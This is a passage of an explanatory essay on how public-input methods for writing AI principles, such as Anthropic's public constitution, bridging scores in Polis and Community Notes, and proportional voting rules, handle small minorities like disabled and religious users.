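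The lower BBQ scores are a real benefit to disabled users, but they don't measure access. A model can avoid stereotypes about wheelchair users and still put its answer in a table that a blind person's software reads out in the wrong order. Religious users may want accurate answers about their practices as well as unprejudiced ones. BBQ doesn't test for that accuracy either, and the study included no evaluation designed with disabled or religious users.

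The training prompts may also have been poorly suited to teaching the disability principle. The researchers used the same prompts for both models, although those prompts may not have been relevant to some of the public's principles. Anthropic says this was "likely a mistake". If few of the prompts came from someone who needed an accessible answer, the model had few chances to learn what the principle meant. Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

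### What the votes cannot show

The organisers couldn't sample by race because PureSpectrum's tools didn't allow it, and they didn't sample by disability or religion either. Huang and colleagues chose not to break the votes down by the demographic information they did have, because they were worried about privacy and about claiming that their participants spoke for particular groups. They acknowledge that a breakdown might help ensure that marginalised people are well represented.

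Their caution is reasonable, since a handful of participants can't speak for all disabled people. But it leaves open whether disabled people wrote the disability statements, whether they supported those statements more than other participants did, and which of the excluded statements they would have chosen instead.

The researchers used the overall votes to calculate a polarisation index for each statement. The index is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when agree and disagree votes are equal. The median was 0.25, and they argue that low polarisation reduces the risk that subgroups will reject the principles because they feel unrepresented.

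That holds for large subgroups but not for small ones. If 20 of the 1,002 participants reject a statement and everyone else approves it, the index is only 0.04, even if those 20 include every blind person in the sample. The index also measures division only over statements that people voted on, so it doesn't capture the omission of a group's main demand if that demand never became a statement.

Missing votes make the views of small groups even harder to detect. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, although their totals imply 38. Either way, the average participant voted on about an eighth of the 275 statements. If 2 percent of participants were blind, the average statement would have received votes from about three of them, too few to tell whether blind participants as a group supported it.

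The ballot also didn't measure how strongly people felt. Huang and colleagues note that some principles probably matter more to people than others, and that they didn't weight the statements to reflect this. The final list therefore gives "most friendly" and "least scary" the same weight as the principle on disability.

### Checking the list for justified representation

With 1,002 participants and 75 places, the quota is 13.4, so a group needs 14 members to claim a place. The public constitution almost certainly satisfies justified representation (JR), because the selected statements all had at least 72 percent support. It would fail only if at least 14 people all approved the same excluded statement and approved nothing in the constitution.

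Extended JR would be easy to satisfy too. If 130 of the participants were disabled, they would make up more than nine quotas and so have a claim to nine principles they support. The principles on honesty, kindness and safety would meet that claim many times over, so the list would pass without any principle about disability.

Every statement behind the public constitution had more than 60 percent approval, so the filter that Halpern and colleagues used on other Polis data would remove them all. All 75 places therefore went to statements with broad approval, and any 14 participants who shared a contested demand could fairly say that none of the places reflected it.

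But those 14 people are hard to find in the data. At 34 votes each, only about two of them would have voted on the statement they all supported. If statements reached people at random, about 15 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on any given pair of statements, and about two on any given set of three, so an analyst can't easily tell whether people who support one demand also approve other things on the list. Software can predict the missing votes, but its predictions for a small group would depend largely on how everyone else voted.

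It isn't clear whether to count the 75 principles or the 95 ideas, and counting the ideas lowers the quota to 11 people. Participants voted on the original statements, not on the principles as merged and reworded. One final principle says that AI should be accessible and "flexible", but a person who agreed with the first didn't necessarily agree with the second.

### Later exercises in public input

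OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) took a different approach. It studied public views on the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. They could write their explanations in their own language but had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

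The researchers also had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time on average. Where the participants' and the model's rankings differed most, either a researcher or a reasoning model proposed changes to the document. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. In deciding, they considered safety policy and practical constraints as well as the public's rankings.

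This procedure doesn't use opinion groups or GAC, but it has a similar weakness. OpenAI says the work focused on preferences "shared across the crowd" and leaves disagreement among participants to future research. An average can easily hide a small group's disagreement. If 2 percent of participants disagreed with the AI model's ranking every time, overall agreement could still be 80 percent as long as everyone else agreed about 82 percent of the time.

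The participants also had less control over the subject than those in the 2023 experiment, who could submit their own statements. OpenAI chose the prompts in advance, though participants could write their own criteria for judging the responses. A blind participant could therefore object to an inaccessible answer, but only if a prompt gave her a reason to think of it. Unlike an approval vote, however, a written explanation can convey how much something matters.

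Personalisation may solve part of the problem without a vote. OpenAI says its current work updates a single set of defaults, but that future work could define several, each reflecting a different perspective or value system. A blind user who can switch on image descriptions for herself doesn't need 85 percent of other people to want them. But her settings don't affect how the model describes blind people to an employer or a teacher, so rules about that would still have to apply to everyone.

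OpenAI researchers have since published data that they invite others to use to study differences in preferences. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria drawn from participants, so that others can examine why people preferred one response to another. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback methods such as collective alignment.

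Researchers at Duke University have tried to build proportionality into an earlier stage of the process. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) start from people's written descriptions of the values AI should follow. A language model splits these into separate principles, and software groups the ones with similar meanings using proportionally fair clustering, a method meant to keep different value groups represented. The researchers cap the number of clusters on the assumption that each should represent at least three of the contributed principles, so even a rare concern has some chance of getting its own cluster.

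A language model then summarises each cluster as a candidate principle, and the software selects the candidates with the highest scores. For principles drawn from people's general values, the score measures how central a candidate is among all the contributions, which Bell and colleagues call a "soft proxy for consensus". A rule about screen readers could therefore become a candidate and still not be selected, because few other people had written anything like it.

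## Evidence from Polis, Facebook and Community Notes data

The votes behind the public constitution come from a single Polis conversation. Researchers have also tested bridging on French elections, other Polis conversations, comments about campus protests, links on Facebook, and fact-checks on X (formerly Twitter). Some of these datasets are far larger, but they mostly cover opinions, topics or languages, so applying the results to disabled or religious people requires a further inference.

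### How much the Polis score depends on the grouping

Blair and colleagues compared the Polis score with two of their own, pairwise disagreement and the p-mean score, using approval ballots from the 2002 and 2007 French presidential elections. Every voter gave a view on every candidate, so any difference between the rankings came from the formulas and not from missing votes.

The 2007 data cover 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, had 47 percent approval, and his supporters were politically varied. Both new scores ranked him first, but the Polis score ranked him 11th and put Laguiller first, whose support was lower and more concentrated. In 2002, when Bayrou had 33 percent approval in a field of 16, the Polis score ranked him second.

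The multiplication in the Polis score makes such a result possible. Suppose the software finds four groups of equal size, and Bayrou's approval in them is 90, 60, 36 and 2 percent. His average is 47 percent, but the product is only 0.0039. A candidate with 25 percent approval in every group would score about the same. An election with 12 candidates may also produce lopsided groups more easily than a conversation with hundreds of statements. Opinions of Bayrou make up a twelfth of the data used for clustering, so people who reject him are fairly likely to end up in the same group.

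Bayrou is the sort of candidate a bridging score should find, so the method failed at its own task here. The failure shows how much the score can depend on the way the software divides people into groups. It isn't evidence of a bias against small groups, because the candidate who benefited had a narrower following than Bayrou.

A smaller check in the same paper shows this more directly because it uses a real Polis conversation, with 371 statements. When Blair and colleagues used Polis's own opinion groups, they reproduced its scores almost exactly. When they instead did their own clustering, following the Polis method as closely as they could, about 11 percent of pairs of statements changed order, and one statement's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main difference was that Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, while the researchers clustered everyone once at the end.

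A change of that size could decide whether a minority can block a rule. In the earlier example with 1,000 voters, the speed rule's score fell by about 0.7 when the disabled voters gained their own group.

### Missing votes

Blair and colleagues then hid some of the French votes to see how well each formula could recover its own ranking. They kept between 5 and 95 percent of the votes and ran 20 trials at each level. They deleted votes at random in one version and imitated how Polis chooses the next statement to show in the other, which gave some candidates many more votes than others.

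They measured the match with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Identical rankings give 1, and a negative value means more pairs switched order than kept it. When votes were deleted at random, the Polis ranking deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half remained. With the imitation of Polis's own procedure, the Polis ranking's tau was negative at low observation rates in both elections. The two new scores remained stable.

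The median Polis conversation has 15.5 percent of its possible votes, which is within the range where the Polis score did badly. The paper says this is probably because the score relies on a single clustering step, which becomes unreliable when most votes are missing.

However, the comparison with real conversations may be too harsh. When 15 percent of votes are kept, the average voter has fewer than two votes on a ballot with 12 candidates, but 30 in a conversation with 200 statements. Blair and colleagues also describe dropping anyone with fewer than seven votes, as Polis does. If they applied this rule after deleting votes at random, only about two of the 2,836 voters in the 2007 data would have remained at the 15 percent level. The short list of candidates may therefore explain part of the collapse. On three smaller datasets with 60 to 82 voters, the Polis score performed closer to the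 new ones, but still worse overall.

Sparse voting is a problem for small groups under any formula, as it was with the public constitution. The paper also covers a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, where 339 voters cast 15.7 percent of the possible votes. If seven of them were blind, the average statement would have received about one vote from those seven. A more stable score would not add any information about their views.

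A stable formula can also be unfair. The test compares each formula's ranking after votes are deleted with its own ranking on the full data, so a formula that always put the access rule last would pass perfectly. In a real consultation, whether a vote is missing may depend on how much the candidate matters to the voter, but the simulated deletions didn't reflect this. The experiments also don't identify any minority among the voters.

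### Proportional lists on recorded votes

Halpern and colleagues tested whether their adaptive version of proportional approval voting (PAV) works with realistic numbers of people. They used 13 Polis datasets, each with 87 to 1,000 voters and 31 to 1,719 statements, and assumed that each person votes on 20 statements. For each dataset, they chose lists of five, seven and ten statements, which made 39 test problems.

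A list passed the test if every omitted statement would add less to the PAV score than the limit given earlier for extended justified representation (extended JR). The best version of the adaptive method produced a passing list in 83 percent of cases. In the rest, no omitted statement would have exceeded the limit by more than a third. A simpler version, which collects votes on every statement equally often and discards earlier votes after each change to the list, often failed.

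Plain approval voting failed the test in 38 percent of cases, even with access to everyone's votes on everything. Its 62 percent pass rate is still better than one might expect from a method that doesn't aim for proportionality. A list that fails the test may also still satisfy extended JR, because passing is sufficient but not necessary.

The effect on individual voters is clearer in a second dataset, which combines votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative. It has 608 voters and 2,135 comments. The table compares two lists of ten, both made with the full set of votes.

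| Share of voters who approve | Plain approval voting | PAV-based list |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more of the ten comments | About 60 percent | About 40 percent |
| None or one of the ten comments | About 25 percent | Under 10 percent |

The proportional list takes some comments from people who had many and gives at least a few to people who had almost none. The adaptive method produced a similar distribution with only 20 votes per person, or about six votes per comment.

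These results support proportional selection over plain majority voting, but they don't compare it with bridging, because Halpern and colleagues didn't include the Polis score. The researchers also had to predict the missing Polis votes, and those predictions are probably least accurate for small groups. With at most ten places, a group needed at least 10 percent of the voters to have any claim to one.

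Revel and colleagues, who proposed adding JR to an existing ranking, did test it against bridging. Their data come from two Remesh sessions in the summer of 2024, each with about 300 Americans, on campus protests and the right to assemble. For each of ten questions they picked the top eight comments by three different scores:

- engagement, which is the total number of approvals,
- diverse approval, which is the Remesh score with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants as the groups, and
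- a text score from Google Jigsaw's Perspective classifiers, which rate qualities such as curiosity, nuance and respect.

They then picked eight comments again, this time with the shortcut that guarantees JR. The last column of the table shows how much higher the average score was without the guarantee.

| Score | Lists that met JR without being required to | Participants with no comment they approve, before JR | After JR | Score advantage without JR |
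|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 3 of 10 | 18 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Diverse approval | 5 of 10 | 15 percent | 4 percent | 6 percent |
| Text classifiers | 10 of 10 | 4 percent | 2 percent | 18 percent |

The bridging score failed justified representation (JR) on five of the ten questions. With about 300 participants and eight comments selected, the quota is 38 people. On each of those five questions, at least 38 people approved the same comment but approved none of the eight selected. Bridging across three political groups didn't prevent this, perhaps because the same people within each group kept approving the selected comments.

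Requiring JR lowered bridging only slightly, and the necessary loss may be even smaller than the loss shown in the table. The text classifiers' lists already satisfied JR on every question, so they needed no changes. Their 18 percent loss comes entirely from the shortcut, which picks popular comments first whether or not the list needs them. A slower method that searched for the best list satisfying JR would have kept the original eight comments, as it would for the five bridging lists that met the standard from the start.

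When comments were ranked by engagement or diverse approval, the JR requirement improved representation in all three political groups on every question, although JR doesn't use political labels. This is encouraging for groups that an organiser hasn't named, provided they are large enough, but six blind participants out of 300 would still have no claim to representation. The study counts anyone who approves at least one comment on the list as represented, so it doesn't measure whether people got the comment that mattered most to them. It also relies on Remesh's predictions of missing votes, and it re-ranks old comments without testing how people respond to the new lists.

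There is particular reason for caution about the text classifiers' strong result. Revel and colleagues suggest that Remesh may predict more approval for longer comments, which the classifiers also tend to favour. They cite earlier research in which civility classifiers were more likely to mark comments as uncivil if they were in African American English or about experiences of racism. A score that represents most participants in one discussion could still lower the ranking of a minority's account of how others treat it.

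### Controversial topics on Facebook

The comments in the Remesh study all answered a set question, whereas a social media feed mixes many subjects. *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) examines bridging in feeds using a dataset of 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging improved the quality of the websites among the top-ranked links, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

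The improvement in quality counts in favour of bridging, since a feed that promotes unreliable sites can harm minorities too. But the same preference for broad approval causes the loss of controversial topics. If the best link about gun control has 40 percent approval from the side that likes it less, and hundreds of recipes have 80 percent, a single ranking fills the top of the feed with recipes, and the whole subject of gun control can disappear even if nobody dislikes that link.

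Milli and colleagues suggest that a bridging-based ranking covering many topics may need to take topic into account to preserve a range of them. The simplest way would be to compare links only with others on the same topic, then reserve some places in the ranking for each topic. The gun control article would be ranked against other articles about gun control, but not against the recipes. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, since it comes from the failures of a ranking that ignored topics.

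A list of rules for an AI model could likewise reserve places for topics such as accessibility, religion and honesty. The access rule would then have to outscore only other accessibility rules, not the honesty rule. But somebody would have to decide which topics to include and how many places each one gets. Bridging within a topic could still favour a vague rule about being accessible over a specific one about screen readers.

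The Facebook study measures controversy, which is different from minority status. Gun control divides two large groups that both have strong opinions. Most people don't object to screen readers but may not care about them. A ranking that restored every controversial topic might therefore still leave out a concern too obscure to be controversial.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch, has used bridging on a large scale for several years. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts on X, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears under the post for everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other rate it highly enough.

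Instead of dividing people into groups as Polis does, Community Notes places each rater and each note at a point on a continuous line, using only the pattern of ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, model each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. Raters and notes at one end of the line have positive factors, fᵤ and fₙ, and those at the other end have negative ones. When the two signs match, the model predicts a higher rating. The model uses fₙ to account for partisan support, and only iₙ counts as the note's score.

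For example, suppose that half the raters have a viewpoint of +1, half have a viewpoint of −1, and the baseline is 0.5. On each side, 80 percent of raters rate note A helpful. Everyone at +1 rates note B helpful, as do 20 percent of those at −1. Note A's ratings fit an own term of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0. Note B's ratings fit an own term of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.4, because 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 is 1 and 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.4 is 0.2.

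If nine-tenths of the people who rate note B come from the side that likes it, 92 percent of its ratings will be positive. An earlier version of Birdwatch promoted any note with at least 84 percent helpful ratings, so it would have shown note B and not note A, whereas the bridging model does the reverse. Bridging protects minorities in some cases, because a hostile camp needs support from the other side to publish a misleading note about a religious group, however many raters it has.

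In surveys of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen by the model seemed helpful to people across the political spectrum more often than notes chosen by the old rule. People who saw the notes were also significantly less likely to share the posts. These results are good evidence that bridging works as intended across the political divisions the surveys measured.

### Minorities off the main axis

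A single line can represent only one main kind of disagreement. Suppose a post claims that an app works with screen readers, and 1,000 people rate a note saying that it doesn't. The raters include 100 disabled people, 50 at each end of the line. All 100 find the note helpful, but only a tenth of the others do, so 95 of the 500 raters at each end, or 19 percent, find it helpful. The model therefore gives the note a viewpoint of zero and an own term of −0.31, as if people of every viewpoint found it unhelpful.

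The same thing happens when all 100 disabled raters reject a note and everyone else approves it. Each side gives 90 percent approval, the note's own term is 0.4 and its viewpoint is again zero, so the model treats the note as excellent common ground. As on Polis, a scattered minority can't block a note even if all its members reject it.

Community Notes does have one advantage over Polis for such a group. It ignores people who don't rate a note, whereas Polis counts a pass as a vote. If only the 100 disabled people rated the screen-reader note, it would have complete support from both ends of the line and a high own term. Wojcik and colleagues report that most ratings in the Birdwatch pilot came from people who came across the post during normal Twitter use, so followers of the post's author were more likely to rate the notes on it. A note on a post that circulates mainly among blind users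 might therefore reach sympathetic raters from both political sides, but a note on a widely shared post would also attract many raters outside that group.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether one axis is enough by refitting the basic Community Notes model to 212.9 million public ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people. They found that a second axis improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen, while a third added little. The first axis matches left and right in politics. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

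Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most disagreement on it. With one axis, the model records the notes in that second group as mildly divisive and not very helpful, and loses the information that people at one end of the second axis supported them.

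X may have been right to withhold some of those notes. Some may have been worse, and if X wanted agreement across both divisions, it would have good reason to withhold a note that splits people over trust in institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos don't take a position on whether X should publish such notes. They also found that the notes' own terms were just as low with two axes as with one. A second axis shows who supports a note, but the note still won't appear unless X changes the publication rule.

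Likewise, an axis for disability could record that disabled raters supported the screen-reader note, but the note's overall support would still be low. This information could help disabled raters block a harmful note if the rule required approval from both ends of every axis, but to help them get a note published, the rule would have to give weight to strong support from one end.

Other divisions could still matter despite the weak third axis, because the test measures how much an axis improves predictions across all ratings. If 2 percent of raters differ from everyone else on a small share of notes, an axis that described them perfectly would hardly change the average. Trust in institutions divides the whole population, so the study shows that the single axis omits something large, but it doesn't measure how notes about disabled or religious people fare.

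X's published code keeps one axis "to avoid overfitting", according to Andreou and Sirivianos, and the company expects to add more axes as the data grow. The current system is more complicated than the original model because it combines results from separate models for some topics and groups of raters, but each still describes viewpoint with a single number. A note whose viewpoint is 0.5 or more in either direction can't appear, even if its own term is high. Other rules require a minimum surplus of helpful ratings and filter out raters with a poor record.

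The topic models partly address the problem that Milli and colleagues found, because they let the main division differ by subject. A model for a topic such as disability could place disabled and non-disabled raters at opposite ends of its line. But it would still require agreement between the two groups, so disabled people would again gain only the power to block.

Filtering raters by their record raises another concern. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026), who argue that moderation by consensus pressures people with minority views to rate as the majority does, and who would weight raters by demonstrated reliability instead of agreement. "Minority" here means anyone who often disagrees with the outcome, regardless of religion or disability.

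### How many notes appear, and in which languages

Most Community Notes are never shown. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) covers four years of data in 103 languages, in which only 8.3 percent of notes reached "Helpful" status and 87.7 percent stayed at "Needs More Ratings". The remaining 4 percent or so were rated "Not Helpful". Notes therefore fail far more often because their ratings are too few or inconclusive than because raters reject them.

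This makes the published notes a poor guide to what contributors want to say. If a note about a small religious community stays at "Needs More Ratings", its absence doesn't show that people considered it and found it unhelpful. The post also looks the same as one that nobody disputed. Andreou and Sirivianos cite earlier research which found that attaching warnings to some false headlines made the others seem more accurate. If notes have a similar effect, communities that rarely get them could be worse off than without the system.

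Differences between languages provide some evidence about small communities. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation and fact-checking across languages, reports that 10.9 percent of notes reached "Helpful" status in languages with more than 1,000 notes, compared with 7.34 percent in languages with 100 to 999. Among languages with more than 1,000 notes, Polish had the lowest rate (5.83 percent), followed by Dutch (6.86 percent).

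Another 48 languages had fewer than 100 notes each, and 42 of them had no notes rated "Helpful". Small numbers may explain some of this, because some of those languages may have had very few notes. Even at a rate of 7.34 percent, a language with two notes would have an 86 percent chance of getting none published. Small numbers don't so easily explain why 17 of the 48 languages had at least one note rated "Not Helpful" while only six had one rated "Helpful". In the languages with more than 100 notes, "Helpful" ratings almost always outnumbered "Not Helpful" ones.

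Andreou and Sirivianos asked whether the bridging rule itself disadvantages small languages. X had published 7.76 percent of Greek notes, compared with 10.85 percent of notes worldwide. When the researchers compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 percent, slightly above the worldwide rate. Only Hindi remained below it. The shortage of published notes therefore came mainly from having too few raters, not from how the formula treated their ratings.

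This supports their recommendation to recruit more raters in the languages the system serves least. But even for a language with a large community, the number of ratings is only part of the difficulty. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, a small minority of raters supplies most ratings, and authors tend to write notes that match their own position on both axes. New raters who all shared one viewpoint would do little to help notes meet the bridging requirement.

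Language is also an imperfect stand-in for minority status. Greek speakers give most of the ratings on Greek notes, so they aren't outnumbered there. A blind person who writes in English has many more potential raters than just other blind people. More ratings would help her note get a decision, but most would come from sighted people who don't use a screen reader and may not understand why the correction matters.

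## Experiments with other ways of combining opinions

Tests on recorded votes can compare formulas, but the people who cast those votes never saw the resulting lists. In four other projects, researchers took participants through a whole procedure and then asked them about the result. Two used bridging with groups that the organisers had named. In the other two, a language model wrote either several statements for different sets of people or a single one for everybody.

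### Five statements for 100 people

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues piloted their procedure for balanced justified representation, which matches equal numbers of people to each statement on a list. They recruited 100 US residents online, stratified by age, gender and race, and asked how far a chatbot should adapt to individual users. Participants read background material, considered three example situations, and answered four open questions about the rules they wanted and the arguments for and against them. They also rated six example statements.

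The list had five places for 100 participants, so each statement had to represent 20 people. GPT-4 wrote candidate statements from the participants' answers and predicted how each participant would rate each candidate. For the first place, the software picked the candidate whose 20th-highest predicted rating was best. Lower ratings had no effect, so a candidate wasn't penalized if everyone else disliked it or didn't care. The Polis score would have penalized it for either reaction.

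When the researchers gave GPT-4 a large set of participants, the statements it wrote tended to be "milquetoast", probably because they were meant to satisfy everyone. Its statements were better when the software first picked one participant, found a few others who agreed with that person, and prompted GPT-4 for a statement that suited this small cluster. Four of the five final statements came from such clusters.

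Each statement named "the most important rule" for personalisation, gave a reason and added an example. The five rules were:

- give users control over how much the chatbot adapts and what data it gets,
- let users choose whether it remembers their data,
- put privacy and data security first,
- avoid false or misleading information, and
- emphasise privacy and ask for consent before collecting data.

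Fish and colleagues then showed the list to 100 new participants and matched 20 of them to each statement. Of the 100, 75 said that their statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". The test was fair in one respect, since the new participants' answers hadn't shaped the list. The ratings also have some bearing on intensity because of how the statements were worded. Anyone who fully endorses one agrees that its rule matters most.

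But the new participants rated only these five statements, and a list chosen by GAC or by plain approval might have done just as well, since hardly anyone objects to privacy. Four of the five statements are about privacy, which may be what equal shares require if four-fifths of the public care about it most. Even so, a developer learns little from the fourth privacy statement that wasn't in the first, and a concern shared by only five of the 100 participants was not entitled to a place on the list.

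A later version of the paper includes a pilot on abortion, where opinions conflict much more. Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". Fish and colleagues looked for groups whose members would all have been better represented by a statement from a comparison list than by one from the generated list. The largest such group had five people, who gave the top rating to a statement in favour of making abortion a crime in all cases. In the reverse test, nine people matched to the comparison list would have preferred a pro-choice statement from the generated list. The generated list therefore left a smaller group dissatisfied, but five people with a firm and unpopular view still lacked a statement that suited them.

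The method also depends on how well a model can predict what people think. On the abortion data, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7 percent of the time. The model could easily do worse than these averages for people whose views are rare in its training data. Fish and colleagues say that researchers must study and counteract biases against particular groups and viewpoints before anyone relies on the method for important decisions. They also suggest that participants vote on one another's original statements, and that organisers adopt the model's list only if none of those statements gives a group a valid objection. This would reveal when the model had weakened a demand, provided that a full quota of people had made that demand.

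### A budget of words

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaced the fixed number of places with a limit on the total length of the list. Each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the participants. If nine of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, ordinary justified representation would allow a list that gives both opinions equal space. The new version gives the nine people 90 percent of the words and the tenth person 10 percent.

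The number of people who can claim a statement now depends on its length:

people needed = words in the statement × participants ÷ word budget

If 1,000 participants share a budget of 400 words equally, 20 of them (2 percent) could claim the eight-word rule "Describe images for people who use screen readers." The other 980 could use their 392 words on eight rules of 49 words each, making a list of only nine rules. A group that small would otherwise need a list of 50 rules to get one of its own. Small groups have trouble getting short, specific demands past a bridging score, but a word budget lets them include one using only a few words.

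The evidence for this version is weaker than the evidence for the first. Boehmer and colleagues tested it on four datasets drawn from drug reviews and a Polis conversation, and it did better than four other methods on satisfaction and proportionality. But the people who wrote those texts never rated the lists, so the satisfaction scores are a language model's estimates.

### Guidelines with support in every named group

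Konya and colleagues used the lowest group's agreement rate to draft their 2023 guidelines for AI assistants. They ran the same procedure three times, once for each subject. Each run took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 Americans. First, 250 to 300 people wrote responses and voted on them. GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring responses into 30 to 40 clauses, and the organisers kept 7 to 15. Experts revised those clauses, a second group of 250 to 300 people commented on the revision, and a final group of 1,000 said whether they supported the result.

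| Policy | Overall support | Christians | Other religions | Not religious | Lowest of all reported groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 77% | 70% | 70% (women, Black participants, people with no religion, people without a college education) |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 82% | 75% | 81% | 75% (other religions) |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 76% | 79% | 81% | 72% (Republicans) |

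At least 72 percent of Republicans, Democrats and independents alike supported the guidelines on vaccines, which is an impressive result for bridging. The figures by religion are harder to interpret because Jews, Muslims, Hindus and everyone else outside Christianity share one column. Konya and colleagues drew the groups so that each had at least 100 members, which is sensible because a percentage based on ten people means very little.

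That column has the lowest support for the policy on wars and conflicts, a subject on which Jewish and Muslim Americans may well have had particular concerns. The sample for this policy was about 2 percent Jewish and 1 percent Muslim, or roughly 30 people out of 1,000. About 120 participants belonged to non-Christian religions, and about 30 of those didn't support the policy. These could have been all the Jewish and Muslim participants, which is unlikely but consistent with the published percentages.

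None of the 11 clauses on medical advice mentions disability or accessible formats.

Yet this procedure gave minority concerns a chance that the vote on Anthropic's public constitution did not, because bridging decided only which responses went into the first draft. When doctors asked for guidance on which medical sources to trust, the organisers added a clause ranking them. The clause stayed in with 64 percent support in the final vote, which would have been too little for the public constitution. An accessibility expert could therefore have proposed a clause about screen readers without needing nearly everyone to support it. However, the organisers found their experts through personal contacts, and the paper lists doctors, AI policy specialists, UN staff and veterans of earlier vaccine dialogues, but no disability or religious organisations.

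Participants in the second stage could also raise objections, and Konya and colleagues suggest adjusting a policy to meet the concerns of people who don't support it. How much this helps a small group depends on whether the organisers notice its comments among several hundred others.

The support figures may also be too high, because the sample was more enthusiastic about AI than the public and enthusiasts liked the guidelines more. Among people mainly excited about AI, 87 percent supported the medical advice policy, compared with 54 percent of those mainly concerned. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be as much as 10 points lower. Hispanic people were also underrepresented, making up 7 percent of the sample but 19 percent of the population.

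The paper acknowledges that a search for consensus doesn't help when people disagree and somebody still has to decide, so it proposes a more general score that averages the groups' agreement rates with adjustable weights. One setting weights each group by the square root of its size, so that small groups count for more than their share of voters but still less than large groups. In the earlier example with 1,000 voters, this would raise the access rule's score from 0.19 to 0.27 if the organiser named the 100 disabled voters as a group. That is still far below the honesty rule's 0.90, but higher than the p-mean scores could give it. Konya and colleagues didn't try this setting in their three runs.

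### Three sides in a peace dialogue

Konya and colleagues applied the same method to a real conflict when they worked with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024, and they had to decide who counted as a side. Palestinian citizens of Israel may not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians, and a two-way split could have marginalised them. The organisers therefore made them a third side, next to Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They identified this group from their knowledge of the region rather than with clustering software.

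Each side first held its own dialogue. Participants listed their values, hopes for the future and "red lines", things they would not do or accept from the others. This let each group settle on its main concerns before anyone else voted on them. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue.

Between rounds, a small group of Israelis and Palestinians discussed the results, which once led to a better rule. One Israeli red line forbade justifying the attack of October 7th. Some participants worried that this would also forbid explaining why the attack happened. They agreed that "justification" meant calling the attack morally right and that explaining its causes was acceptable. A bridging score could only have kept or dropped the original statement.

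The joint dialogue produced five demands for world leaders, each with at least 90 percent agreement on every side, and five messages to people in the region. In the final vote, participants also ranked the statements within each list. The rankings below give the three sides equal weight.

| Message to people in the region | Lowest agreement on any side | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
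| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 92% | 3 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

The message about occupation had the lowest agreement but came second in the ranking, while the one with the highest agreement came fourth. Among the demands to world leaders, recognising both sides' trauma also had the lowest agreement and ranked second. If the organisers had kept only the four messages with the highest bridging scores, they would have lost one that participants ranked near the top. With so few participants, differences of two or three points mean little, but the gap between 84 and 92 percent is larger. Asking for a ranking takes little effort and gives some information about priorities, but participants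 can't rank a statement that bridging has already removed.

A call for an international coalition to help rebuild Gaza also did well, with at least 93 percent agreement on every side, so bridging can select a specific concern if other people sympathise with it. These participants were probably more sympathetic than most, because they had all chosen to work for peace. Konya and colleagues warn that the wider public may hold more entrenched views, and that scores based on agreement may favour "anodyne" statements over concrete ones.

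Readers can't tell what the smaller groups lost, because the organisers published only selected statements and no separate figures for each side. They did this to prevent anyone from using the results to stir up division. Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank also voted as one side, so those from Gaza had no veto of their own.

### One statement, revised after criticism

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to write a single statement, rather than a list, that a whole group can endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 participants, who met in small groups in the UK to discuss divisive questions, including Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and universal childcare.

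Each participant first writes an opinion. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second predicts how much each participant would endorse them. The system aims for the highest approval from the group. Participants then critique the chosen statement, and the system uses their critiques to revise it.

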